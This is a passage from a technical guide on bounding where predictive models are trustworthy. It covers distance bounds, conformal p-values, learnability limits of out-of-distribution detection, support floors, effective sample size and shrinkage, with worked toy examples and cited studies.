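5. Discard outliers, meaning values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. (This limit is the upper whisker of a box plot.) The largest remaining value is the bound.

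A new input gets its index from the nearest training example in any fold, and it lies outside the area if that index exceeds the bound. The reasoning is that cross-validation tested the model at distances up to the bound, so its error estimate covers inputs at those distances. The builder has almost no evidence about how the model performs beyond the bound.

The toy set has a single predictor, so steps 1, 2 and 4 rescale every distance equally and can be skipped. Leaving out one example at a time gives four distances of 0.1, four of 0.2, one of 0.3, and one of 1.4 for the example at 1.4. The 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.1 and 0.2, so the whisker is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Step 5 discards the 1.4, which leaves a bound of 0.3. A and B are both 0.1 from their nearest example and pass, while C, at 1.6, does not.

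B passes only because it is close to the example whose distance step 5 discarded. That example no longer affects the bound, but it is still in the training set, so it counts as B's neighbour. Counting the training examples within the bound, instead of checking only the nearest, would show that B has just one.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in a preprint of the same paper, used the 95th percentile of the cross-validated distances instead of the whisker. To choose it, they simulated 81 environmental variables as functions of European climate data, so they knew the true value everywhere. They then trained 972 random forests (models that average the predictions of many decision trees) on samples of 25 to 100 locations. With this bound, the cross-validation error differed from the true error inside the area by only 0.002 on average.

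In one example with 50 sample locations and values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The dissimilarity index correlated with the size of the true error at 0.71, or at 0.62 without the importance weights.

The published paper replaced the percentile with the whisker rule, and Meyer, Milà and colleagues kept that rule in the May 2026 manual for their software, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models*. The change matters most for small samples. In the toy set, one extreme distance out of ten raises the 95th percentile to about 0.9, so a query at 0.7, in the middle of the widest gap, would pass under the percentile rule.

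Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, tested the whisker rule on a similar simulated map with 100 sample locations. The true error inside the area was below the cross-validation error for both random and clustered locations. With random locations, the cross-validation error was 0.05, and the true error was 0.044 inside the area and 0.10 over the whole map. With clustered locations, the cross-validation error was 0.11 and the true error inside the area was 0.078.

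These simulations suit the method because, as Meyer and Pebesma point out, the predictors explained the answer so well that most errors came from gaps in the training data. Where the predictors explain the answer poorly, other sources of error dominate and the index predicts errors less well. Meyer and Pebesma also note that the importance weights have no formal statistical justification, and that the predictors' units affect the index more than they should. Replacing a predictor with its logarithm makes no difference to a random forest, which uses only the order of the values, but it changes the distances and can change which inputs pass.

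### How the choice of folds moves the bound

Leaving out one example at a time produces a tight bound, because every example keeps its closest neighbour. Suppose the builder instead splits the toy set into two folds, the five lowest values and the five highest. The distances to the other fold range from 0.2 to 2.1 and the whisker is at 1.3, so the bound rises from 0.3 to 1.0. The query at 0.7 now passes, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

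| Rule | Bound | A (−0.6) | 0.7 | B (1.3) | C (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage above 3p/n | 0.6 | in | in | out | out |
| 95th percentile, leaving out one at a time | 0.9 | in | in | in | out |
| Whisker rule, leaving out one at a time | 0.3 | in | out | in | out |
| Whisker rule, two folds | 1.0 | in | in | in | out |

The choice of folds matters just as much for spatial predictions. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma clustered 500 sample points tightly around 50 locations. With random folds, almost every point had a near-duplicate in another fold, so the bound was low and the area small. The cross-validation error was 0.021, and the true error inside the area was 0.024. When they left out whole clusters instead, the area was considerably larger, with a cross-validation error of 0.039 and a true error of 0.043.

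Each bound was therefore right for the error estimate from the same folds. But someone who used the larger area with the error from random folds would report half the true error.

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing folds that imitate the conditions in which the model will be used. The distances between held-out and training locations should match the distances between the places to be mapped and the samples. For a map of plant species in South America, switching from random folds to these raised the estimated error from 24.2 to 33.3 species and lowered the estimated share of variance explained from 71% to 47%.

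A mapmaker knows in advance where the model will make predictions. Builders of most other systems must rely on past queries or guess. If they expect remote queries and choose the folds accordingly, the bound goes up and more of those queries pass, with a larger expected error. A high bound set this way does not show that the model predicts well on unfamiliar inputs.

### Conformal p-values

None of the rules so far fixes the false-alarm rate on new inputs in advance. A conformal p-value does this for any score, by comparing the new input with a calibration set:

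p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

Here s(x) is the OOD score of the new input and n is now the number of calibration cases. The guard flags the input if p(x) is at or below a chosen level α. If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100, or 0.04, so the guard flags the input at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. (Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use scores that fall as inputs become stranger, so their formula has the inequality the other way round.)

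The guard flags an in-distribution input with probability at most α. To see why, suppose the new input comes from the same process as the calibration cases and no two scores are equal. The n + 1 scores are then exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, so the new score has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of holding any rank. If it is the k-th highest, p equals k/(n + 1). So p takes each of its n + 1 possible values with equal probability, and the chance that it is at most α cannot exceed α. Ties only raise p, which makes false alarms rarer.

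This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the data or the quality of the model, but the builder must decide how to compute the score before looking at the calibration cases. Using p-values is equivalent to setting a bound on the score. For example, with 99 calibration cases and α = 5%, the guard flags an input when its score is above the fifth-highest calibration score.

With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the guard needs at least 99 cases to flag anything at the 1% level. With ten cases, the smallest p-value is 1/11, or about 9%, so the guard can't flag any input at the 5% level, even one as far out as C.

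Ninety-nine calibration cases are enough to flag an input at the 1% level but too few to be confident of the false-alarm rate. The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the builder might have drawn, and Bates and colleagues stress that a builder has only one. The false-alarm rate for that set depends on which cases it happens to contain. If the scores are continuous, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the target rate, and ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With n = 99 and α = 1%, the chance that the true rate is more than twice the target is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%.

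With n calibration cases at level α, the relative spread of the rate shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα). Keeping the spread near 10% at the 1% level requires about 10,000 cases. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 cases, the true rate could quite possibly be above 1.5%.

They also show how to adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the guarantee holds for the builder's own calibration set at every level α at once. With 1,000 calibration cases, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. Larger p-values mean fewer flags, so the adjusted test misses more out-of-distribution inputs.

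Exchangeability can also fail if the inputs drift after the calibration cases are collected. The guard may then flag far more than a fraction α of current ordinary inputs. *ConfHit* (2026) cites extensions of conformal p-values to covariate shift, which are useful if the guard is meant to accept the shifted inputs rather than flag them.

### Testing many inputs at once

A guard that tests 10,000 in-distribution inputs at the 1% level will flag about 100 of them. If a person has to review every flag, the builder may care less about the false-alarm rate than about the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong.

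The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this share for a batch of m inputs. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Here α is the target false discovery rate.

The usual proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values from one calibration set are dependent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, averaged over calibration sets, because it remains valid under this kind of positive dependence.

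The procedure requires very small p-values when OOD inputs are rare. With a batch of 10,000 and a target of 10%, flagging 100 inputs requires p-values of 0.001 or less, and so at least 999 calibration cases. If only one input in the batch is OOD, flagging it alone requires a p-value of 0.00001 or less, and so at least 99,999 calibration cases.

The dependence between p-values distorts Fisher's combination test more. This test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or more. They derive a corrected version, which builders should use instead of the textbook formula when testing whole batches.

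### Bounds tied to error

A bound can have a low false-alarm rate and still let inaccurate estimates pass, so some methods set the bound based on how the model's error changes with the OOD score.

Meyer and Pebesma suggest computing the cross-validation error in a sliding window along the dissimilarity index and fitting a curve to it. The user picks the largest tolerable error and reads the matching bound off the curve. Ordinary folds may produce few large distances, so Meyer, Milà and colleagues repeat the cross-validation with folds made from clusters of similar examples. They begin with as few as three clusters, which forces the model to predict far from its training data. This probably also raises the bound, since cross-validation now covers greater distances.

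Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, developed a more complete method for models that predict the properties of materials. Their OOD score comes from a kernel density estimate of the training data:

d(x) = 1 − density at x / highest density at any training example

The score d is 0 at the densest training example and rises towards 1 as the density falls. With the normal bumps of width 0.5 from the toy set, d is 0.00 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.999 for C. Schultz and colleagues used a bump that drops to exactly zero at a fixed distance, so d is exactly 1 for any input at least that far from every training example.

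They then needed cases on which the model fails. As well as ordinary cross-validation, they grouped the training data into two or three clusters, left out one cluster at a time, and resampled within the clusters to get more test cases. They sorted the test cases by d into ten bins and compared each bin's error with that of a naive model that always predicts the training average:

relative error = root mean squared error / standard deviation of the training answers

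The naive model scores about 1, so a bin counts as in-domain if the real model scores below 1 and out-of-domain otherwise. The final bound is the value of d that separates the two kinds of bin with the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted cases that are in-domain) with recall (the share of in-domain cases that the guard accepts). A user can instead require a minimum precision.

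The tests used four kinds of model on five datasets: the diffusion of atoms in metals, the strength of steel, the embrittlement of steel under radiation, the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, and a synthetic function. Relative error generally rose with d. In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, a single bound separated the bins perfectly, and the lowest F1 among the other four was 0.76.

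Separating ten bins is easy if the error rises steadily, though, and Schultz and colleagues warn that choosing the best bound on the same bins can overfit. Their results for individual predictions are a harder test. They counted a prediction as in-domain if its error was smaller than the average deviation of the training answers from their mean. F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations, but in seven of the 20 the precision equalled the share of in-domain cases and the recall was 100%, so the chosen bound accepted practically everything. If 64% of the cases are in-domain, a bound that accepts every input has an F1 of 0.78, so F1 is a poor way to choose a bound when most inputs are in-domain. The score d was still informative, since it ranked the cases better than chance in all 20 combinations.

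Requiring high precision can greatly reduce recall. In a test on the diffusion data, Schultz and colleagues used chemical knowledge to label materials as similar or dissimilar to the training set. The bound with the best F1 was just under 1, with 64% precision and 80% recall. Reaching 95% precision required lowering the bound to 0.45, which reduced recall to 20%, so the guard rejected four in five of the materials it should have accepted.

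Doing better than the training average is also a low standard. On the synthetic data, Schultz and colleagues cut the tolerated error for individual predictions to a quarter. The bound for a random forest fell from 1.00 to 0.74, precision rose from 93% to 97%, and recall fell from 86% to 73%. When they cut the tolerance to a hundredth of the original, precision fell to 19%. Distance from the data can show where a model fails badly, but it can't separate very accurate predictions from merely good ones.

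Schultz and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty estimates stay reliable far from the training data. Each of their models was an ensemble of models trained on different samples of the data, and they used the spread of the ensemble's predictions as an error bar. They rescaled the error bars using cross-validation, so that the actual error divided by the error bar should follow a standard normal distribution. Then they measured how far this ratio departed from that distribution in each bin, and compared the result with a naive model that always gives the same prediction and error bar.

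For random forests, the departure generally grew with d, and on all five datasets a bound on d perfectly separated the bins where the error bars beat the naive ones from those where they didn't. Results for the other models were mixed. Overall, F1 was above 0.7 in 11 of the 20 combinations, and for linear regression on the synthetic data no bin had useful error bars. Error bars far from the data can therefore be inaccurate as well as wide. This is a reason not to rely only on a threshold on the model's confidence, which may be least reliable for the inputs where a check is most needed.

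The method fails when the predictors carry no information about the answer or the error bars are uncalibrated, because every bin is then out-of-domain and no useful bound exists. It also fails when the training data don't form distinct clusters, because leaving one out then produces no test cases far enough away to show where the error begins to rise. Kernel density works less well with many predictors, although in one test F1 fell by only about 0.09 when the number rose from 50 or fewer to as many as 1,000. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) added this kind of kernel-density guidance to 33 models of materials properties.

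### Why in-distribution data cannot fix the miss rate

A builder can use a calibration set to set the false-alarm rate because it is a sample of the inputs that could cause false alarms. The miss rate depends on the OOD inputs, and the builder usually has no sample of those. With its bound of 0.3, the toy guard catches every faulty reading if a broken sensor always reads 3.0, but misses every one if the sensor always reads −0.6. The training data are the same in both cases, so the builder can't use them to tell which fault will occur.

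A conformal guarantee controls only how often the guard flags in-distribution inputs, so it doesn't show that the guard can detect OOD inputs. If the OOD score were a random number unrelated to the input, the p-values would still be valid, and a guard at the 1% level would flag 1% of in-distribution inputs and miss 99% of OOD inputs.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, formally define what it means for OOD detection to be learnable. They consider a learning method that is given only in-distribution examples and must produce a rule that classifies in-distribution inputs and flags the rest. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the method's expected error approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve. This must hold for every pair of in-distribution and OOD processes that might occur.

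OOD detection is provably not learnable if any pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions might occur, except in the trivial case where the available rules all flag the same inputs. The difficulty comes from overlap between the two distributions. Suppose each places a tenth of its inputs in the same region. If 1% of queries are OOD, accepting inputs in that region causes errors on 0.1% of all queries, while flagging them causes errors on 9.9%. If 90% are OOD, accepting them causes errors on 9% and flagging them on 1%. The right choice depends on how common OOD inputs are and where they fall, and in-distribution examples don't provide that information.

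Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the available rules, detection can remain unlearnable even when the two processes never produce the same input. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger version, with no restriction on the rules and no limit set in advance on the number of examples. A finite sample always leaves gaps, and without further assumptions, inputs in those gaps could come from either process.

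Both papers also identify assumptions that make detection possible. The most useful one for a builder is that every possible OOD input lies more than some distance τ from the support of the training distribution, which is the region its examples can come from. Every training example lies in that region, so under this assumption an input within τ of a training example cannot be OOD. A guard that accepts exactly those inputs never accepts an OOD input. As training examples accumulate, they fill the region, and the false-alarm rate falls towards zero. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the region has a known maximum size, the builder can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance.

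This guard is a bound on nearest-neighbour distance, so the theory supports using one if the builder can justify τ. That justification has to come from knowledge of the application, such as which faults a sensor can develop or which objects a camera might see, because the training data can't supply it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images when the out-of-distribution images differ clearly in both content and style.

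In practice, builders estimate the miss rate on stand-ins, such as a different dataset or the clusters that Schultz and colleagues left out. The estimate applies to inputs like those tested. A guard that catches 95% of house numbers may still miss most blurred photographs, so anyone reporting a miss rate should always name the inputs used to measure it.

### When OOD inputs are rare

As the ODIN figures showed, a guard with good error rates can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a guard catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

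| | OOD | In-distribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are right. In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, the guard catches a share c of them and the false-alarm rate is f, then

share of flags that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Catching all 100 OOD inputs instead of 80 would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 14% to 17%, because the 495 false alarms would remain. To make half the flags correct while still catching 80 inputs, the builder would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8%, and estimating such a low rate takes a large calibration set. The share also depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. With the same guard, it is 64% if they make up 10% of inputs and under 2% if they make up 0.1%.

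A p-value is easy to misread for the same reason. An input with a p-value of 0.05 does not have a 95% chance of being OOD. In this example, 86% of the inputs that the guard flags at the 5% level are in-distribution.

The guard may still be worth having. With it, only 0.2% of the inputs the model answers are OOD, down from 1%. If a person reviews every flagged input, catching the 80 OOD inputs takes 575 reviews, or about seven for each one caught. The guard is therefore worthwhile if the harm from using the model's estimate on an OOD input is more than about seven times the cost of a review. That is almost certainly the case for a drug dose, but almost certainly not for a film recommendation.

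## Setting a support floor

A bound on the distance to the nearest training example lets query B through. To stop it with a support floor, the builder has to decide which examples are relevant and how many are enough.

### What to count

The simplest method is to count training records by group, such as women in their sixties. A decision tree forms its own groups by splitting the training examples with a series of yes-or-no questions. For each new input, it returns the average answer in the final group, or leaf, that the input reaches. Tree software usually lets the builder set a minimum leaf size, which acts as a support floor during training. Another option is to count the training examples within a set radius of the input. Chen and Shah (2018) point out in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* that trees can be seen as a version of this, in which training determines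 which examples count as near.

Which cases to count depends on what is being estimated. For the average answer in a group, the relevant cases are the training examples that went into the average. For a model's error rate in a group, they are held-out cases, because a model usually does better on examples it was trained on. For the effect of an action, they are only the cases in which somebody took that action.

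### From a tolerated error to a count

Suppose a group has n cases, a share p̂ of them had some outcome, and the true rate is p. If the cases are independent and come from the same process as the new input, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for n gives the floor:

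n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

Estimating a rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence means setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The floor is then 3.69/0.02 ≈ 184.4, which rounds up to 185 cases.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible rate, so it usually asks for more cases than necessary. The textbook approximation, n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/ε², gives smaller floors but depends on the rate:

| Tolerated error, 95% confidence | Hoeffding | Approximation, rate 50% | Approximation, rate 10% |
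|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 97 | 35 |
| 5 points | 738 | 385 | 139 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 2,401 | 865 |

Halving the tolerated error quadruples the floor. Increasing the confidence from 95% to 99% raises the floor much less, from 185 to 265. The last column depends on a rate that the builder seldom knows in advance, and its approximation is poor when the group contains only three or four events.

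By the same formulas, 30 cases with a rate of one half give a 95% interval that extends about 18 percentage points either way. If a model makes no errors in 30 cases, its true error rate could still be near 10%, since a model that errs 9.5% of the time has a 5% chance of getting 30 in a row right. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without an error.

These floors cover only the noise in the answers. The cases must also be similar enough to the new input, and Chen and Shah handle the two requirements by splitting the tolerated error in half. One half is for the noise that remains after averaging a limited number of answers, and the other is for bias, which arises when distant neighbours' answers differ systematically from the right one. With a total tolerance of 0.1, the noise may take up 0.05, which raises the Hoeffding floor to 738 cases. If the rate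 changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, all 738 must lie within 0.25 of the input to keep the bias within the other 0.05. If only 1% of the training data lies that close, the builder needs about 73,800 examples in total.

A larger radius brings in more cases but also more bias, so a high count doesn't help if the builder got it by widening the neighbourhood. Chen and Shah note that the rate of change is hard to estimate on real data, so builders can calculate the floor for noise much more reliably than the radius.

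### Floors set by convention

Many organisations use a floor of 30 without deriving it from a tolerated error. The US National Center for Health Statistics, which publishes national health figures, combines that floor with a check on precision. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rules:

1. Suppress a proportion based on fewer than 30 people.
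2. Otherwise, calculate a 95% interval by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities and works even with few events.
3. Suppress the proportion if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide.
4. Publish it if the interval is no more than 5 points wide.
5. Between those widths, suppress it if the interval is wider than 130% of the proportion itself.

At the National Center for Health Statistics, a person reviews any proportion of 0% or 100% before the agency decides whether to publish it. Surveys have further rules because their respondents are often not independent. The agency's standards for rates and counts (National Center for Health Statistics, 2023) also combine a minimum sample size with a limit on relative interval width.

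The width rules often matter more than the count. A result of 15 out of 30 meets the minimum count, but its interval runs from 31% to 69%, which is wide enough that the agency would suppress it. At a rate of one half, 40 cases are too few, but 50 are enough.

The relative rule treats a proportion and its complement differently. If a model is wrong in 3 cases out of 30, the interval for its error rate is 24 points wide, or 244% of the 10% estimate, so the error rate fails. The interval for its accuracy is equally wide but 27% of the 90% estimate, so the accuracy passes. Parker and colleagues would publish the accuracy and add a footnote that the complement may be unreliable. A builder who borrows these rules should apply them to the error rate, since that is what the guard is meant to limit. A 10% error rate passes if it is based on 10 errors in 100 cases.

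A count is not very informative by itself, as a recent study of contract-reading software shows. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) tested a language model that searched each of the 102 contracts in a test set for 41 kinds of clause. For each kind, Tekin required at least 30 contracts that contained the clause, to measure how much of it the model found, and at least 30 that did not, to measure how often the model returned text when the clause was absent.

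Only nine of the 41 kinds of clause met both requirements. The number depends heavily on the floor, since 18 would pass with a floor of 20 and two with a floor of 40. Two kinds, the document's name and the parties to it, appear in every contract, so their false-positive rates are undefined. None of the 404 slices that combined several properties had enough contracts.

Passing the screen did not mean that the model worked well. Minimum-commitment clauses passed, with 32 contracts containing one and 70 without, but the model returned text for all 70 contracts without one. Passing means only that there are enough contracts to measure performance, and the measurement may still be rough. Tekin gives the example of 27 successes in 30 trials, which has a 95% interval of about 74% to 97% and so can't establish a success rate of 90%. For governing-law clauses, the model produced no false positives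 in 19 contracts, but the upper limit on the false-positive rate is still about 17%.

An error rate can also look good because the model never answers. The threshold-setting data contained no examples of source-code escrow clauses, so the system returned nothing for them. Its false-positive rate was 0%, but it missed all five relevant passages in the one contract that had them. Tekin concludes that a floor of 30 doesn't determine what error rate is acceptable or how certain the estimate must be. The builder has to choose both based on the consequences of a wrong answer.

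### Local point density

Schumacher and colleagues apply a neighbourhood count to environmental maps. Their local point density is the number of training examples within the distance that bounds the area of applicability, measured with the same scaled and weighted predictors. This count is zero outside the area and at least one inside.

In the toy set, that distance was 0.3 when leaving out one example at a time. Four examples (−0.8, −0.7, −0.5 and −0.4) lie within 0.3 of A, one (1.4) lies within 0.3 of B, and none lies that close to C. A floor of three therefore rejects B, although the OOD bound admitted it. The choice of three is still arbitrary, because even four cases determine a rate only to within about 68 percentage points by Hoeffding's inequality. A floor this low only rules out estimates that depend on one or two examples.

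Schumacher and colleagues tested whether the count predicts error better than the distance to the nearest example does. They used the simulated map from their test of the whisker rule, for which they knew the true value at all 82,405 points. They trained one random forest on 100 locations scattered at random and another on ten clusters of ten. On average, a point on the map had 18 similar training examples in the random design and 31 in the clustered one.

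They then estimated the error at each point without using the true values, by the sliding-window method that Meyer and Pebesma suggested for setting a bound. One curve related cross-validation error to the distance to the nearest example, and the other related it to the number of similar examples in the other folds. They compared the errors expected from each curve with the true errors using R², where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

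| Sampling design | R² using distance | R² using the count | Typical miss using distance | Typical miss using the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Clustered | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The count predicted error better than distance did in both designs. Its advantage was small for random locations when measured by the root mean squared difference between expected and true error, and larger for clustered ones. Where the error expected from distance was furthest from the true error, the count was often low, which suggests that some points looked safe only because they had a single close neighbour. Points inside the area of applicability but with low counts had larger errors than expected from cross-validation. But in the clustered design, the count greatly overestimated the error in some regions. The R² values also compare averages over windows, so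 they are less informative about the error at any single point.

A builder can use the count curve to choose a floor, just as they can use the distance curve to choose a bound. This bases the floor on the model's measured performance, whereas the Hoeffding calculation treats the estimate as a simple average of nearby answers.

Schumacher and colleagues also mapped the number of plant species across South America, using a random forest trained on 703 locations. The count of nearby training examples ranged from 0 to 163 and averaged 50. Patagonia and parts of the Andes were far from the training data and had few examples nearby. In the western Amazon, the nearest training example was usually close but few others were, so the count predicted larger errors than the distance did. Nobody knows the true number of species at every point, so the map shows where the distance and the count disagree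 but not which is right.

The simulated map is a favourable test for the count, as it is for the dissimilarity index, because gaps in coverage caused most of the error. Schumacher and colleagues add that a low count doesn't always mean a poor estimate, since one example may be enough if there is little noise and the answer changes slowly nearby. A high count doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The count also depends on the radius and the importance weights, which vary from model to model. With the radius of 1.0 that two folds gave for the toy set, the query at 0.7 has three neighbours instead of none and passes the floor.

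### How many cases an estimate rests on

Counting neighbours suits a model that learns mainly from nearby examples. Other models also use distant ones, so the number of neighbours can understate the data behind an estimate. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, measure this for models that predict the risk of an outcome. They ask how many similar patients would give an equally stable estimate if a doctor simply averaged their outcomes. The answer is

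N* = Var(Y | x) / Var(p̂(x))

where Y is the patient's outcome, coded 0 or 1, and p̂(x) is the predicted risk. The numerator is about p̂(1 − p̂). The denominator is the variance of the prediction across models trained on different samples of the same size. If the predicted risk is 10% with a standard error of 3 points, N* is 0.09/0.0009, or 100 patients. For a plain group average, N* equals the number of cases in the group.

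For most models there is no formula for the denominator, so Thomassen and colleagues simulate new outcomes from the fitted model, retrain on them 200 times, and measure how much each patient's prediction varies. For a straight-line fit no simulation is necessary, because leverage already measures this variance, and N* is simply one divided by the leverage. The toy set shows how far this can differ from a count of neighbours:

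| Measure of support | A (−0.6) | 0.7 | B (1.3) | C (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples within 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Examples within 1.0 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| N* for a straight-line fit | 9.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Thomassen and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the same 23,034 heart-attack patients to predict death within 30 days. The median N* was 2,532 for logistic regression, 353 for a boosted-tree model, 193 for a neural network and 4 for a random forest. On patients from other countries, all the models ranked patients by risk about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how stable an individual estimate is. A large training set also doesn't guarantee much support for each patient, since even with logistic regression, one patient's prediction rested on the equivalent of 12 people.

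A high N* does not mean that the prediction is right, because the measure assumes that the model is correct and so ignores bias. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship can be very stable and still wrong almost everywhere. A floor on N* therefore favours rigid models, so a builder should use it to compare patients under one model, not to choose between models. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* applies similar reasoning before training, to work out how many participants a study needs for each person's predicted risk to have a narrow enough interval.

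### When raw counts mislead

All these floors assume independent cases. If a database contains three copies of every record, a count of 30 represents only ten people. Repeated measurements of the same person cause a milder version of the problem. NHANES's *Reliability of Estimates*, a tutorial for users of a large US health survey, corrects for it by dividing the count by the design effect, the ratio of the estimate's actual variance to its variance under simple random sampling. For groups of m cases with correlation ρ between any two cases in a group,

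effective count = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*Predicting intradialytic exercise intolerance in maintenance hemodialysis patients* used 896 records, seven from each of 128 patients, and corrected the total to an effective count of 376. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. At that correlation, more sessions from the same patients could not raise the effective count above about 555, so going higher would have required more patients. Parker and colleagues require both the actual and the effective count to reach 30.

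Wrong labels are harder to detect because they don't lower the count. Suppose the true rate of a complication is 5%, but clerks record the wrong answer in a random 10% of cases. The recorded rate will be close to 14%, and more records will only narrow the interval around that wrong figure. If the builder knows the mislabelling rate, perhaps from checking a sample by hand, a formula can correct the estimate. The correction also magnifies the noise, which in this example raises the Hoeffding floor from 185 to 289 records.

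A count is also misleading if someone chose the radius or the groups after seeing the results. Anyone who wants B to pass a floor of three can widen the radius to 1.5. Searching for groups with good results is a subtler mistake. If a model errs 10% of the time everywhere and a builder checks 20 separate groups of 30 cases each, there is a 58% chance that at least one group will contain no errors. A decision tree searches this way automatically, because it chooses its splits to make the answers within each leaf as similar as possible.

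The safest remedy is to choose the groups on one part of the data and count cases and errors on another. If the builder fixes the groups in advance but wants the guarantee to hold for all of them at once, dividing δ by the number of groups is enough. With 41 groups, this raises the floor for an error of 10 points from 185 cases to 371.

With a fixed floor, some people will also almost never get the model's estimate. If a group makes up 0.5% of patients, the hospital needs 37,000 records before the group reaches 185. Until then, every member of the group gets the fallback, which may be slower or worse. A strict floor can affect most patients if the model is unstable. In a model of treatment outcomes for HIV patients, *Machine learning quantifies immuno-virological interactions* found a median N* of 3.9, with 60.8% of patients below 5.

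Merging small groups into larger ones raises the count but can hide how little data the small groups have. If ten women have a complication rate of 30% and 290 men have a rate of 10%, the combined group of 300 passes the floor with a rate of 10.7%, far below the women's rate. Thomassen and colleagues imagine a patient who hears how many similar people her estimate is based on and asks, "but were any of them women?" Builders should report coverage separately for each group that matters. If one group has much lower coverage, collecting more data from it will usually help more than lowering the floor.

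### Shrinking small-group estimates

Under a hard floor, a group with 184 cases gets no estimate and a group with 185 gets one based entirely on its own data. Shrinkage avoids this jump by combining the group's average with the overall average:

estimate = (n × group average + m × overall average) / (n + m)

m is the weight given to the overall average, measured in cases. Its best value is the variance of outcomes within a group divided by the variance of the true averages between groups. If groups differ little, m is large and the estimates for small groups stay close to the overall average. For example, if the overall rate is 10% and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, m is about 20.

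Suppose 3 of 5 patients in a small group had a complication. The group's own rate is 60%, but the shrunken estimate is (3 + 2)/(5 + 20), or 20%. A group of 500 with the same rate would get an estimate of 58%, because its own data outweigh the other groups'. If the groups are similar in this way, shrinkage reduces the average squared error across them and gives everyone an estimate.

The drawback is that the small group's estimate comes mostly from other people. Its own five patients get only a fifth of the weight, so if their condition causes complications 60% of the time, the estimate of 20% is dangerously low. Adding an interval doesn't solve this, since under the usual model for such rates it runs from about 7% to 37%, which excludes 60%. Shrinking towards a more similar group, such as patients of the same age with related conditions, reduces the risk. Where a wrong estimate could do serious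 harm, it makes sense to keep a low floor too, for instance by refusing to answer when a group's own data have less than half the weight. This means requiring n to be at least m, so the floor in this example would be 20.

### Adding local accuracy to local density

A region can contain plenty of training examples and still be one where the model does badly. Chemists developed the reliability-density neighbourhood to take account of this. It extends the nearest-neighbour method of Sahigara and colleagues, which gives each training compound its own radius based on the distances to its neighbours. The newer method shrinks the radius where the model is unreliable:

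radius = D × (1 − s) × a

Here D is the original radius, s is the standard deviation of the predictions for the training compound from an ensemble of models trained on different samples of the data, and a is the share of those predictions that are correct. The radius shrinks by 2% when s = 0.01 and a = 0.99, and by 89.5% when s = 0.70 and a = 0.35. The guard accepts a new compound if it falls within the radius of at least one training compound.

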